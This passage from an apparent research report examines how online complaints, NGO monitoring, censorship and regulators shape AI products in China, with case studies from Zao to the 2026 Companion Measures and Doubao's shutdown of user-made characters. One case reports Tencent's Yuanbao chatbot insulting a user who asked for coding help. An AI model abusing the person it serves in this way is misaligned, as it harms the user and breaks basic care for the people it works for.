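A single complaint deals with one fault, but outside groups can also publish regular ratings. The evidence suggests that these ratings work when they give the central government something it wants.

Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, studied city governments that were supposed to publish information about how they managed pollution. Working with the Institute for Public and Environmental Affairs, a Beijing organisation, they randomly chose which cities would receive a public rating of how well they obeyed the central rules. The work took five years, according to UC Santa Barbara. The rated cities complied better within a year, and the improvement continued into a second year with further rating. The researchers attribute this mainly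 to the central government's need for information about its local officials, which they say an outside group can supply as long as it does not increase public discontent.

Companies respond to monitoring of this kind too. *Informal regulation by nongovernmental organizations enhances corporate compliance* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a nationwide randomised trial on heavily polluting listed companies. Companies monitored by a non-governmental organisation disclosed more about their environmental record. Disclosure is a modest outcome, since a company can publish better figures without emitting less. But the 2035 Initiative's *Citizen monitoring in China improves local water quality* summarises a 2021 study in which badly polluted urban waterways became cleaner when outside groups shared their monitoring results with local governments.

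In each case the outside group was helping to enforce a rule the central government had already made. The same is true of the factory experiment, in which every complaint cited a national limit. None of these studies tests whether complaints can persuade the government to write a new rule, or to keep one that companies are lobbying against. They also cannot show what happens when an outside group criticises the central government's policy.

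### Which complaints stay online

A public complaint can only work while people can read it. To study what censors remove, King and colleagues collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could delete them, then later checked which had disappeared.

The Harvard team compared the share of posts deleted during sudden bursts of discussion on a subject with the share deleted at other times. For events with potential for collective action, deletion rose by 27 percentage points on average during the burst. For discussions of government policy it fell by one point, and for other news by four, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship. Censors removed about 80% of posts during the collective-action events, whether the writer supported or attacked the state, and about 10% on other subjects. For example, when police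 arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, both posts about him and deletions surged, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

King and colleagues concluded that the censors mainly want to stop people from gathering, and that even harsh criticism of leaders and policies does not in itself make deletion more likely. Their 2014 follow-up study included randomised experiments.

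Other scholars dispute the explanation. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts it with work by Tai (2014), who argued that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy, whether or not anyone might protest. The two explanations overlap for many posts, since a large protest also threatens legitimacy. But King and colleagues would expect many damaging revelations to survive censorship if they were unlikely to bring people onto the streets, while Tai would not.

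Researchers who collect posts before deletion miss anything that a filter blocked automatically or that people were too cautious to write. The 10% figure therefore understates how much criticism the system prevents, possibly by a lot.

A complaint that an app has copied someone's voice looks fairly safe on either account, because it accuses a company and doesn't call for street protests. It becomes riskier when the victims begin to organise or blame the regulator for approving the app. In the county experiment, hinting at joint action was an effective way to get an answer, but the man made the hint on a government forum where officials nearly always read a post before releasing it. Someone with an AI grievance who made the same hint publicly on Weibo would be closer to what censors delete.

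### From factories to AI companies

The factory experiment is the best evidence on how Chinese companies react to complaints that officials can see. How well its results apply to AI depends on the kind of harm.

The volunteers could cite a number showing that a plant was over its limit, and anyone could check it online. Breaches of some AI rules are almost as easy to check. A missing filing number is visible on the screen, and so is a missing label on a video that everyone knows to be artificial. A copied voice is harder, because someone has to judge whether the public would recognise it. There is no agreed limit for emotional dependence on an AI companion, and most of the evidence is in the company's own records. The tests that models must pass before launch have numerical thresholds, but the public never sees continuously updated results. Complaints about AI should therefore work best for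 the simplest breaches, which may not be the most harmful.

The cost of a fix varies in much the same way. Restoring a label or removing one voice from a menu is like switching the equipment back on. Making a companion app less absorbing reduces the use that the company earns money from, and retraining a model costs money directly. The factory results don't show that a post with a handful of likes would be enough to get a company to do either.

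Pollution is also more local than harm from AI. The people who breathe it live near the factory, under the same officials who supervise the factory and would have to deal with a protest. An AI company's users live all over the country, so if an app made in Hangzhou harms someone in Chengdu, officials in Hangzhou have little reason to fear a protest, and they may value the company for its taxes and jobs. For this reason, the experiments probably overstate what a complaint about AI to a local regulator would achieve. The CAC regulates nationally and could take a wider view, but no experiment has measured how a national regulator reacts.

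AI companies might be more responsive than factories for two reasons. First, their superiors and regulators see less of what goes wrong, so a threat to report a fault could sway them as it swayed county governments, even though it did not sway environment bureaus. Second, most factories sell to other businesses, while a chatbot maker can lose users very quickly. Makers of finished goods reacted no more than others, but this is only weak evidence against the second reason, because few shoppers know which plant made what they buy.

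However, some AI companies own the platforms where people complain. ByteDance runs both the Doubao chatbot and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Tencent runs both the Yuanbao chatbot and WeChat. The steelworks in the experiment could not take down Weibo posts, but a company that hosts criticism of its own product can make that criticism harder to find without asking a censor. Outsiders would struggle to prove it had done so.

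The evidence is also old. King and colleagues' best-known example is from 2011, the letters to mayors are from 2012 and 2013, and the county requests are from 2014. Even the factory experiment, published in 2024, took place in 2020. Since 2022, Chinese platforms have displayed each user's province beside their posts, and large accounts that discuss public affairs now have to show their owners' real names. Tighter control could weaken public complaints, because fewer people will risk complaining and censors may remove more of what they post. It could also make the remaining complaints more alarming to officials, who know what the writers risked. Experiments run before these changes can't show which effect is larger.

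Researchers could run a version of the factory experiment on AI labels. They could collect AI-generated videos that lack the required label, report some privately and some publicly, leave the rest unreported, and count how many in each group are later labeled. This would test Chinese AI companies in a case where the rule is clear and violations are cheap to fix, the conditions under which the pollution results give the most reason to expect an effect.

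## Cases in which online anger changed an AI product, and cases in which it did not

Disputes over real AI products are weaker evidence than experiments because complaints aren't randomly assigned. But they do involve AI companies and show what those companies did afterwards. The table compares seven disputes from 2019 to 2026 and lists each company's first response separately from any changes it made.

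| Dispute | Who complained, and about what | First answer | What the company changed | Regulator involved first? | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zao face-swapping app, 2019 | Users, about rights over their photos | 1 day | The user agreement; later a promise not to store facial data | Not before the new agreement; a summons came on the day of the promise | Unclear |
| Lofter drawing tool, 2023 | Illustrators, about AI training | A few days | Deleted its post about the tool, which stayed up for the time being | None reported | Does not apply |
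| Fanqie contract clause, 2024 | Novelists, about AI training | Within days | Rewrote the clause and let authors leave it | None reported | Unclear; distrust persisted in 2026 |
| Wuhan robotaxis, 2024 | Residents and taxi drivers, about traffic and lost income | No comment | Nothing visible | City officials backed the service | Does not apply |
| Yuanbao insult, January 2026 | One user, about an abusive reply | Within days | Promised an internal review | Draft rules already out | Unclear |
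| Seedance 2.0, February 2026 | A well-known reviewer, about his copied voice | 1 day | Limited the use of real people's photos | None reported | Yes, in at least one later release |
| Wuhan robotaxi breakdown, March 2026 | Stranded passengers and other drivers | 1 day | Stopped the service for four months | Police, the same night | Partial return in August |

### Zao: new terms within a day

The app Zao let people use a single photo to put their face on an actor in a film clip. The dating-app company Momo released it on Friday 30 August 2019. By Sunday it was the most downloaded free entertainment app in Apple's Chinese store, and it was already facing criticism over its user agreement. According to MIT Technology Review, the agreement gave the developer the right to use every uploaded photo for free, forever, and to pass that right to anyone else without asking.

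On Saturday, Momo changed Zao's user agreement to require a user's consent before the company could use the videos outside the app, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Celeb Deepfake App Zao Changes Rules*. On Sunday it apologized on Weibo and asked for time to fix the remaining problems. By then, WeChat, China's main messaging app, had banned Zao, according to the security company Sophos.

The industry ministry summoned Momo's executives on Tuesday 3 September and told them to review the app and bring its user agreement and data collection into line with the law (TechNode, *Regulator raps Momo over deepfake app Zao's data collection*, 2019). Zao apologised again the same day and promised not to store any facial information (Zhao, *Face-Swap App Zao Apologizes for User ‘Confusion’ and Promises Data Protection*, 2019).

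Momo rewrote the agreement three days before the summons, so the anger probably caused that change. The promise about facial data came on the day of the summons, so the ministry probably deserves at least part of the credit. Regulators may also have influenced the first change, because four agencies, including this ministry, had been campaigning since January against apps that misused personal data.

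Neither concession touched the face-swapping itself. Users could read the new terms, but they could not check what Momo kept on its servers.

The backlash against Zao surprised some observers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, noted that industry leaders had described Chinese users as willing to trade privacy for convenience. Users did download Zao in huge numbers, so they may have been willing to trade some privacy, but on better terms than the app offered.

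### Fanqie: a way out of the clause

Fanqie Novel, which English-language outlets often call Tomato Novel, is a ByteDance platform for serial fiction that pays authors a share of its advertising income. In July 2024 authors began posting about an "AI Training Supplement Agreement" that the platform had added to its contracts. An author who signed it allowed Fanqie to train AI on the novel's text, outline, characters and cover, along with the author's personal information.

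The authors objected because the platform would hold the copyright in whatever the AI wrote, so they might have to compete with imitations of their books. Some feared that Fanqie could then accuse the original author of plagiarism. One writer estimated that the lower-tier authors most at risk make up about 90% of the industry, according to Asia IP's *ByteDance web novel platform’s AI clause sparks author outrage* (2024). The protest drew more than 18 million views on Weibo.

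By 22 July Fanqie had withdrawn and rewritten its AI training agreement, according to Global Times' *Online novel platform embroiled in controversy for collecting AI training material* (2024). The new version described the purpose as building tools for authors, such as one that suggests character names, and let anyone with doubts end the agreement. A day later Fanqie added an option to do so to its writers' app. A representative told the business news service Yicai that authors who had already signed could leave too, according to Lv's *ByteDance's Literature Platform AI Training Supplemental Contract Meets Resistance* (2024).

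This went further than an apology because it gave authors the right to leave the agreement. But each author had to opt out individually, and opting out does not by itself remove a novel from a model that has already trained on it. Fanqie also kept its AI writing tools. Sun (2024) pointed out in *Chinese Online Novel Platform Embroiled in Controversy for Collecting AI Training Material* that the tools' terms gave Fanqie permanent, irrevocable rights over anything an author wrote with them.

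Two years later, Fanqie angered the same kind of author again and did not back down, at least at first. By then, mass-produced AI novels had flooded the platform. In July 2026 alone, Fanqie refused to sign 160,000 low-quality books, including AI-generated ones, and took action against nearly 54,000 more, according to *拒签16万本，清理低质网文超5万本，番茄小说发布7月治理成果* (张, 2026). On 12 October, it announced that authors in the two lowest of its eight ranks would have to finish a book of at least 150,000 characters before applying for a contract. Previously, they could apply after writing 20,000 characters.

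Authors complained that they would earn nothing while they wrote, and some worried that the platform would feed rejected manuscripts to AI. DoNews' *写30万字才能签约，番茄小说背后的600亿生意* (2026) reported that the rule still stood a week after the announcement, though Fanqie may have softened it since. The difference from 2024 makes sense because the opt-out took away some of the platform's training data, whereas dropping the new rule would bring back the work of sorting through unfinished AI-written books.

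### Seedance: one demonstration was enough

ByteDance opened Seedance 2.0, a model that generates video with sound, for public testing on Saturday 7 February 2026. On Monday the technology reviewer Pan Tianhong, known online as Tim, posted a video about it. He had uploaded a photo of his face but no recording of his voice, and the model had produced speech that sounded almost identical to him. By Tuesday ByteDance had suspended this feature, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026).

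The restrictions covered faces as well as voices. Jimeng, the ByteDance service that hosts the model, began blocking uploads of celebrities' faces and requiring an identity check before users could make videos of themselves, as Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reported.

Since a photo doesn't contain a voice, the model had most likely learned to connect Pan's face with his voice from the many videos he has published. If so, it probably couldn't reproduce the voice of someone with no recordings online. It would also mean that ByteDance chose the quicker remedy, because adding a filter on uploads takes days at most, while removing Pan's voice from the model might require retraining it.

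Much of the reaction was milder than anger. Pan called the results "terrifying", but he was also impressed and predicted that the technology would replace traditional film production. Many commenters praised the tool and made clips of themselves playing basketball with LeBron James. Others worried about copyright, and the actor Stephen Chow's agent publicly asked whether AI-generated fight scenes featuring Chow were an infringement. ByteDance was therefore responding to a convincing demonstration that millions of people had watched, while most of them probably still liked the product.

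ByteDance might well have added limits without Pan's video, which explains the timing of the limits better than the decision to add them. Since January 2023, Chinese rules on deepfakes have required services that edit faces or voices to tell users to get the consent of the person shown. OpenAI's rival video app, Sora, had also launched with identity checks for people who wanted to appear in its videos.

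The limits lasted in at least one place. When ByteDance later added Seedance 2.0 to its video editor CapCut, the editor blocked input images with real faces, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. But by then ByteDance had other reasons for caution. It had halted the model's global release during a copyright dispute, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance halts global rollout of Seedance 2.0 amid copyright dispute* (2026).

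### Yuanbao and Lofter: reassurance

In early January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, for help with website code. The chatbot called the user annoying, complained of wasted time and ended with "Get lost now!" The user posted screenshots of the full conversation, which spread quickly. They showed no rude or sensitive prompts from the user.

Tencent apologised for its AI's rude reply in the comments under the post. It wrote that it had checked the log and that the user had done nothing to provoke the reply. It also denied a rumour that an employee had typed it. Tencent called the reply a rare malfunction and promised "an internal review and optimization process", but did not name any change to the product, according to Li (2026), in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*. Tencent had a further reason to look careful, because days earlier, on 27 December, the CAC had published draft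 rules that would forbid human-like AI services to insult people.

Tencent may have been able to offer little more than an apology that week. Zao's lawyers could delete a clause, but a chatbot's rudeness doesn't come from a single line of code that engineers can remove. They can add a filter or retrain the model, but the public would see neither change and couldn't tell a quiet fix from no fix at all. The best evidence would be how often Yuanbao insults people now, which only Tencent has the logs to calculate.

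In 2023, Lofter, a NetEase platform where illustrators share work with fans, tested an AI feature called the "Old Pigeon Drawing Machine" that made pictures from keywords. Illustrators suspected that it had been trained on their work. After a few days of complaints, Lofter deleted its post about the feature and said the training data came from open sources and did not include users' work. It did not take the tool offline straight away, according to KrASIA's *China finds itself in copyright storm*. Gao Yue, an illustrator with a large following on Lofter, wiped her account and then deleted it in protest.

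Removing the post was public relations, because it hid the tool without limiting what it could do. The statement about training data was potentially more useful, but artists could not check it. If it was true, Lofter had little to correct, and the artists may really have been objecting to competition from AI on a site they had helped build.

### Wuhan's robotaxis, before and after the breakdown

Baidu's driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, began in Wuhan in August 2022 and had between 400 and 500 cars there by mid-2024. A ten-kilometre ride cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary ride-hailing car, according to Sixth Tone.

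Residents complained that Baidu's robotaxis drove slowly, stopped for no clear reason and held up traffic. They called the cars "silly radishes", a pun on the service's Chinese name (Fortune, 2024). According to Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*, a local taxi company wrote to officials in late June 2024 that four of its 159 taxis had stopped operating since April because of falling income. The article also reported that drivers petitioned the city's transport authority to limit the service. In July the subject reached Weibo's top ten, NBC New York reported.

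Baidu had no comment on the letter, according to The Thaiger's *Baidu’s robotaxis face backlash from Wuhan taxi drivers*. At the time, it planned to have 1,000 cars in Wuhan by the end of the year. By 2026, Wuhan was its largest fully driverless operation in China, covering 3,000 square kilometres. Any delay the complaints caused to this expansion was brief.

This seems to count against the theory that officials give way to groups who might protest. Wuhan had an estimated 24,000 taxi drivers, who could organise much more easily than an app's users. But officials wanted the city to lead in driverless cars, and public opinion was divided. That July, an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the light, and most comments on social media supported Baidu, according to ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China*. Officials may also have calmed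 the drivers in ways that never became public, such as by asking taxi companies to charge them lower fees.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some on elevated ring roads. They had lost contact with Baidu's cloud system, and their software was designed to stop the car when that happened, according to 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). One passenger waited nearly two hours on an elevated road for traffic police because the emergency button and the phone in the car brought no effective help. Another called customer service more than 20 times before getting through, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Police reported no injuries.

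Baidu stopped taking orders across the whole city the next day. People were furious, but their anger seems to have made little difference. Baidu's cars were blocking main roads and the police were already there, so the company would have had to stop them whatever people wrote online. City transport officials announced on 2 April that they were investigating and pressing the company to fix the problems.

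After the failure, authorities across China suspended permission for robotaxis for several months and restored it in July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. A draft national standard finished in June would require a driverless car to handle a lost connection without remote help. Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts at the start of August after a four-month halt, away from the busiest central streets and without an announcement. In early September, Baidu had still not explained what caused the failure or what it had repaired, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

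Months of complaints about slow traffic and lost work in 2024 led to no visible limit on the driverless taxi service, but in 2026 all of its cars were taken off the road after one evening's breakdown. The breakdown was easy to prove and plainly dangerous. Officials who supported driverless cars also had good reason to act, since another breakdown could have discredited the whole industry. They had no such reason to act on taxi drivers' lost income, which was a sign that the service was succeeding.

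### When a newspaper or an app store applies the pressure

AI products can change without a mass outcry. Before July 2026, reporters at *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a newspaper in Guangzhou, tested several AI companion apps and found youth modes that a child could skip with one tap, unclear AI labels and sexual chat. Local cyberspace offices then stepped in, and several of the apps tightened their identity and age checks, according to *多平台宣布下线AI对话智能体功能！南都曾揭露虚拟伴侣乱象* (付 and 冯, 2026). Both writers work for the newspaper, which has an interest in claiming credit for the changes. The companies also had a deadline to meet anyway, because the Companion Measures were due to take effect in July 2026. The exposé may have determined which apps the officials looked at first.

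Outside China, an app store can remove a product before a regulator acts. In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, a companion app from the Shanghai company MiniMax, from its store worldwide after Reuters reported that the app's characters had sent sexual messages to children. Talkie had about 11 million monthly users, according to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026). MiniMax runs a separate version in China called Xingye (*Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages*, 2026), and Apple removed only Talkie. A Chinese company can therefore lose a product abroad over press reports without having to change what it offers at home.

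Zao's ban from WeChat was similar, since another company controlled the app's access to users. Tencent, which owns WeChat, competes with many of the companies whose apps people share there, so protecting users may not be its only motive for blocking an app.

### What the successes have in common

Zao, Fanqie and Seedance are the clearest cases of a company changing something after complaints. Seven disputes are too few to separate one cause from another, but they are more useful for ruling out explanations.

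Online anger can change an AI product without a famous complainant. Pan Tianhong was famous, but ordinary users objected to Zao's terms, and most of Fanqie's critics were novelists with small readerships. Pan's fame probably helped because millions of his followers knew his voice and could judge the copy for themselves. An unknown person would first have had to convince people that the voice was theirs.

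State media did not clearly help either. *Global Times*, which belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, wrote about Fanqie's agreement after the platform had retracted it. The article reported the authors' fears, but it also quoted a legal scholar who thought short-term legal obstacles could not stop "the historical tide" of AI training.

Online anger seems more likely to change a product when the harm is easy to understand, such as a company claiming permanent rights to users' photos, but that is not enough. A chatbot telling a user to get lost and a taxi blocking the road are also easy to understand, yet the first complaint brought an apology and the second brought no response.

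The cost of the change explains the pattern better. Momo deleted part of a contract, Fanqie added an exit, and ByteDance filtered uploads. These fixes were cheap, like a factory switching its pollution equipment back on. In all three cases, the disputed term or feature was also new, so little income depended on it. Zao's terms were a day old, and Seedance had been open for three days. Apollo Go had been running for nearly two years when the taxi drivers petitioned, and they objected to the whole service.

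Lofter doesn't fit this explanation well. Its drawing tool was new and easy to switch off, and the platform needed illustrators at least as much as Fanqie needed novelists. Lofter still left the tool running at first, which suggests that ease of withdrawal made a concession possible in these disputes but didn't guarantee one.

Zao kept its face-swapping feature, Fanqie kept its AI tools, and ByteDance continued to release Seedance. On this evidence, online anger in China can change an AI product's terms or settings within days, but in none of these cases did anger alone end a product that the company wanted to keep.

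### Disputes that never become news

Even that conclusion depends on which disputes journalists hear about and choose to report. A company that backs down makes a better story than one that ignores its critics. Suppose that 100 complaints about AI products lead to ten changes, and journalists report eight of the ten successes and nine of the 90 failures. Readers will think that complaining works almost half the time (8 of 17 reported disputes), when it works only one time in ten.

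The seven disputes are also skewed towards large companies, which have well-known products and staff to answer critics. The maker of an obscure app may have less reputation to protect and ignore a complaint, and hardly anyone would write about it.

Censorship removes other cases from the public record, probably not at random. If censors mainly delete posts that could lead to collective action, as King and colleagues concluded, the record will be least complete for disputes such as the one over taxi drivers' livelihoods. It's hard to know whether this makes online anger look more or less effective than it is. The missing cases may include the disputes that worried officials most and brought quiet concessions, as well as complaints that failed because censors kept people from repeating them.

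Companies can also withdraw a feature quietly. *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* (吕, 2026) found that in July 2026 the operators of the chatbots Doubao and Qianwen announced that they would drop their custom AI companions, despite users' protests, and that a day later neither app still displayed the notice. That story was too big to hide, but a company that removes a little-used feature after a few dozen complaints may leave no trace, so the record omits some successful complaints as well as many failed ones.

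Momo and ByteDance both acted within about a day, but that speed is only weak evidence that they were reacting to the outcry. A company that expects regulators to summon it has just as much reason to hurry, since a quick response may prevent the summons. In both disputes regulators had rules about personal data or deepfakes to enforce, and the companies' lawyers must have known it.

The dispute over Fanqie's clause comes closest to a case without that threat, because it was mainly about a contract between a platform and its authors. The platform seems to have taken longer to respond than Momo or ByteDance, and it left it to authors to opt out. One comparison can't prove much, but this one is consistent with online anger working partly because regulators might be reading it.

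## What regulators did, and how far public concern moved them

A company that gives in to its critics usually changes one clause or setting in its own product, while a regulator can change what every company in the country offers. Regulators also leave better evidence of what prompted them, because they often publish a draft rule before the final one, and the dates show whether officials were already working on a problem when people became angry about it. In three recent cases (AI companions, labels on AI-made content, and driver-assistance software in cars), officials had at least started work by then.

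### What the Companion Measures require

The CAC published its draft rules on human-like AI on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. It issued the final text on 10 April with the state planning agency, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The rules took effect on 15 July.

China's interim regulations on human-like AI interaction services apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of talking, and that sustain emotional interaction with the user. Tools for customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and research are exempt as long as they don't involve sustained emotional interaction, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*.

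The firmest prohibition is on offering anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative. Companies may offer other companion services to children under 14 only if a parent or guardian agrees.

The duties on dependence cover adults too. A company may not flatter users so heavily that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and it may not make addiction a goal of the service. When it notices that a user is becoming too dependent, it must remind them, with a pop-up or something equally visible, that they are reading AI output. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), all users get a reminder about time every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop and may not try to keep the conversation going.

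If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must respond with calming words and encourage the person to seek help. If the user clearly talks about suicide or self-harm, the company must step in to help and promptly notify a guardian or emergency contact.

A company must submit a security assessment to its provincial cyberspace office when it launches such a service, and again when it passes a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, as Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* pointed out, so officials may have to infer it from figures such as time spent in the app.

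Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health has been harmed. Fines this small would hardly affect ByteDance. An order to stop the service would matter more, as would removal from app stores, which must check a companion app's paperwork before listing it.

### Whose comments counted

People sent their comments to the CAC by email or post, as the December draft instructed, so outsiders have to infer whose comments persuaded the regulator by comparing the draft with the later version.

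| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction with a human-like AI | Only continuous emotional interaction, with a list of exemptions | Makers of general chatbots |
| Training AI on users' chats | Separate consent for all chat data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information | AI companies |
| A user who talks of suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The company must intervene, but not necessarily by human takeover | Companies, and possibly users |
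| Reminder after two hours | Told to take a break | Told to keep an eye on the time | Companies |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed if a guardian consents | Banned | Worried parents |
| Other companion services for minors | Guardian's consent up to 18 | Guardian's consent up to 14 | Companies and older teenagers |
| Virtual relatives for elderly users | Banned | Allowed | Elderly users and companies |
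| Chat records | Users can delete them | Users can delete or copy them | Users |
| Penalties | Warnings, corrections, suspension | Fines added | Regulators |

The change on training data was probably worth the most money to companies. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, called the draft's consent rule the most burdensome of its operating requirements. Almost all Chinese AI companies train on what users type, and existing standards only require them to let people opt out. In February, they predicted that the CAC would soften or drop the requirement, and it did. They also doubted that the CAC would impose such heavy duties on every chatbot in China, which the draft's definition would have allowed, and the final scope is narrower. Both changes resemble what happened to the generative-AI rules in 2023, when companies and experts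 talked officials out of the most expensive clauses.

It is harder to tell why regulators changed the human takeover provision. Companies had good reason to object, because hiring staff to take over conversations at any hour would have been expensive. But Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, had also argued that a stranger suddenly appearing in what the user thought was a private conversation could make things worse. Either concern could have led officials to make the same edit.

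The ban on virtual partners for minors went against the companies' interests. Some companion apps had deliberately targeted children outside the big cities, and a single session could last two or three hours, according to *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (刘, 任 and colleagues, 2026). Parents may well have asked for the ban, but the Chinese government has limited children's gaming for years and probably needed little persuading. The ban also leaves most of the market unaffected, since people aged 18 to 24 make up about 65% of it, by one estimate that Just Security cites.

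The consultation gave adults who were attached to an AI companion little beyond the right to copy their chat records, a right that mattered within three months.

### American deaths and Chinese rules

Companion apps had critics in China before the December 2025 draft, but no Chinese scandal explains why regulators wrote it. Singer and Sheehan observed that China had not yet had an incident as widely publicised as the American ones. They also noted that people in Chinese policy circles often cited the case of Character.AI, an American companion service that a Florida mother sued after her son's suicide. Chinese experts then listed addiction to human-like AI as a risk in a national safety framework in September 2025, three months before the draft.

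Chinese sources mostly fit this account. In *我们还是理性人吗？*, a Fudan University report, 辛 and colleagues (2026) based their case for governing AI companions on American suicides and the lawsuits that followed. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, the lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) wrote, citing media reports, that extreme incidents had hastened the rules, but they did not say where the incidents happened.

People in China may have been hurt even though no case became famous, because censors or cautious editors could have kept a suicide out of the news. Chinese journalists were able to publish milder findings, such as the sexual chat and weak youth modes that *Southern Metropolis Daily* exposed. A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in seven provinces also provided some evidence of a wider problem. According to Just Security, over 20% tended to rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar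 share preferred talking only to AI over talking to real people.

American cases may have been more convenient for officials than Chinese ones. The CAC had not approved Character.AI, so discussing its failures embarrassed no one in Beijing. This is speculation, but it would explain why foreign deaths featured so heavily in a debate about Chinese apps.

Either way, the timing counts against the theory that Chinese regulators wait until a problem at home becomes a crisis, because they acted on a harm they had mostly read about. Public pressure from abroad can also reach Chinese companies, since American parents' grief and lawsuits seem to have done more to put this subject on the CAC's agenda than anything Chinese users posted.

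### The disappearing characters

Several general-purpose Chinese chatbots let users build their own characters, which the apps called agents. These included tutors, work assistants, lovers, video-game heroes and dead relatives. By May 2024, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had more than 8 million agents, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

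Tencent's Yuanbao withdrew the feature on 30 June 2026. Doubao told users on the night of Friday 3 July that their characters would go offline on 15 July. The next morning, Alibaba's Qwen announced that it would disable human-like and user-made agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July, according to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026).

Doubao attributed its shutdown to "product function adjustments", and Qwen cited upgrades and maintenance. Neither blamed the new rules, and neither company answered Caixin's questions, according to *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). But the shutdown date was the day the Companion Measures took effect. *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (金 and 向, 2026) reported that Shanghai's cyberspace office had already briefed nearly 100 platforms on the rules and pressed them to check minors' identities and guard against emotional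 dependence. Three rival companies are unlikely to have dropped the same feature in the same fortnight by chance.

The shutdown upset users and devastated some. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, told Sixth Tone that she had talked to her character for more than five hours a day and that he had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. Another user, Chen, had used recordings of her former boyfriend's voice to build a copy of him, and had exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She joined a group of users defending their rights, tried to move the character elsewhere and paid for a replacement on another platform. She also described her habit as an addiction that made her cling to the past. Her case illustrates both the harm the rules were written to prevent and the harm the shutdown caused.

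Others proposed compromises, such as charging for the feature, or checking users' identities if the worry was about children, according to 吕. Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that some people on Weibo, though, defended the decision as good business or sensible compliance. Some parents of heavy users were relieved.

ByteDance removed the feature on schedule despite the protests. It had rewritten its Fanqie contract within days when novelists complained, and these users were at least as unhappy. But giving in to the novelists meant losing some training data, while giving in here would have meant running millions of unreviewed characters under a rule that had just taken effect. Doubao did keep old chats readable until 15 October, but it had promised that in its original notice, so this wasn't a response to the protests.

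Doubao's notice directed users to Maoxiang, a separate ByteDance app for AI characters. Accounts differ on whether users could take their characters with them. Sixth Tone described a three-month period for migrating characters, while The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* reported that users had no way to move them. 刘 and colleagues' account probably reconciles the two: Doubao let users transfer some data, but not the character's memory of past conversations, which was most of what mattered to someone who had spent two years on them.

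### Did the companies go too far?

The Companion Measures allow AI companions for adults. They exempt tutors and work assistants that don't form emotional bonds, and they promise "inclusive and prudent" supervision graded by risk. Yet the companies behind China's largest chatbots removed user-made characters for everyone. Critics call this over-compliance, meaning that a company facing a vague rule cuts more than the rule requires, and users who were never at risk lose something they valued. Some companies also warned that rigid rules would hold back innovation, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026).

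The rule's scope depends on what counts as "continuous emotional interaction", which it left vague. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write China's technical standards, had proposed that a conversation should fall under the rules if it met any two of three conditions: the AI is reading the user's emotions, the reading affects its answers, and it answers in a structured, empathetic style. The national standards committee had invited proposals for a standard by February. According to 吕, the detailed criteria still hadn't appeared when Doubao and Qwen announced their shutdowns in early July. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticised the final Measures for defining concepts poorly and identifying vulnerable users too crudely, and recommended taking a user's mental state into account.

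User-made characters added to the uncertainty. A user can coax a homework helper into acting like a girlfriend, so a company can't rely on sorting millions of characters into safe and risky ones just once. Lawyers quoted by 刘 and colleagues thought it very risky to run ordinary tools and emotional companions in one app under the same controls, and considered ByteDance's separate app the safest arrangement available.

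That arrangement is also the best reply to the critics. Adults could still create AI characters on Maoxiang, so ByteDance had mostly moved the service rather than abolished it. Separating companions from tools makes it easier to check ages, limit time and watch for people in trouble, without applying the same checks to all Doubao users. On this view, the users' loss came mainly from how ByteDance handled the move. Chen Yu, who studies AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should let people save memories, migrate characters and mourn, rather than treat a shutdown as just another discontinued feature. ByteDance could have done most of that without breaking any rule.

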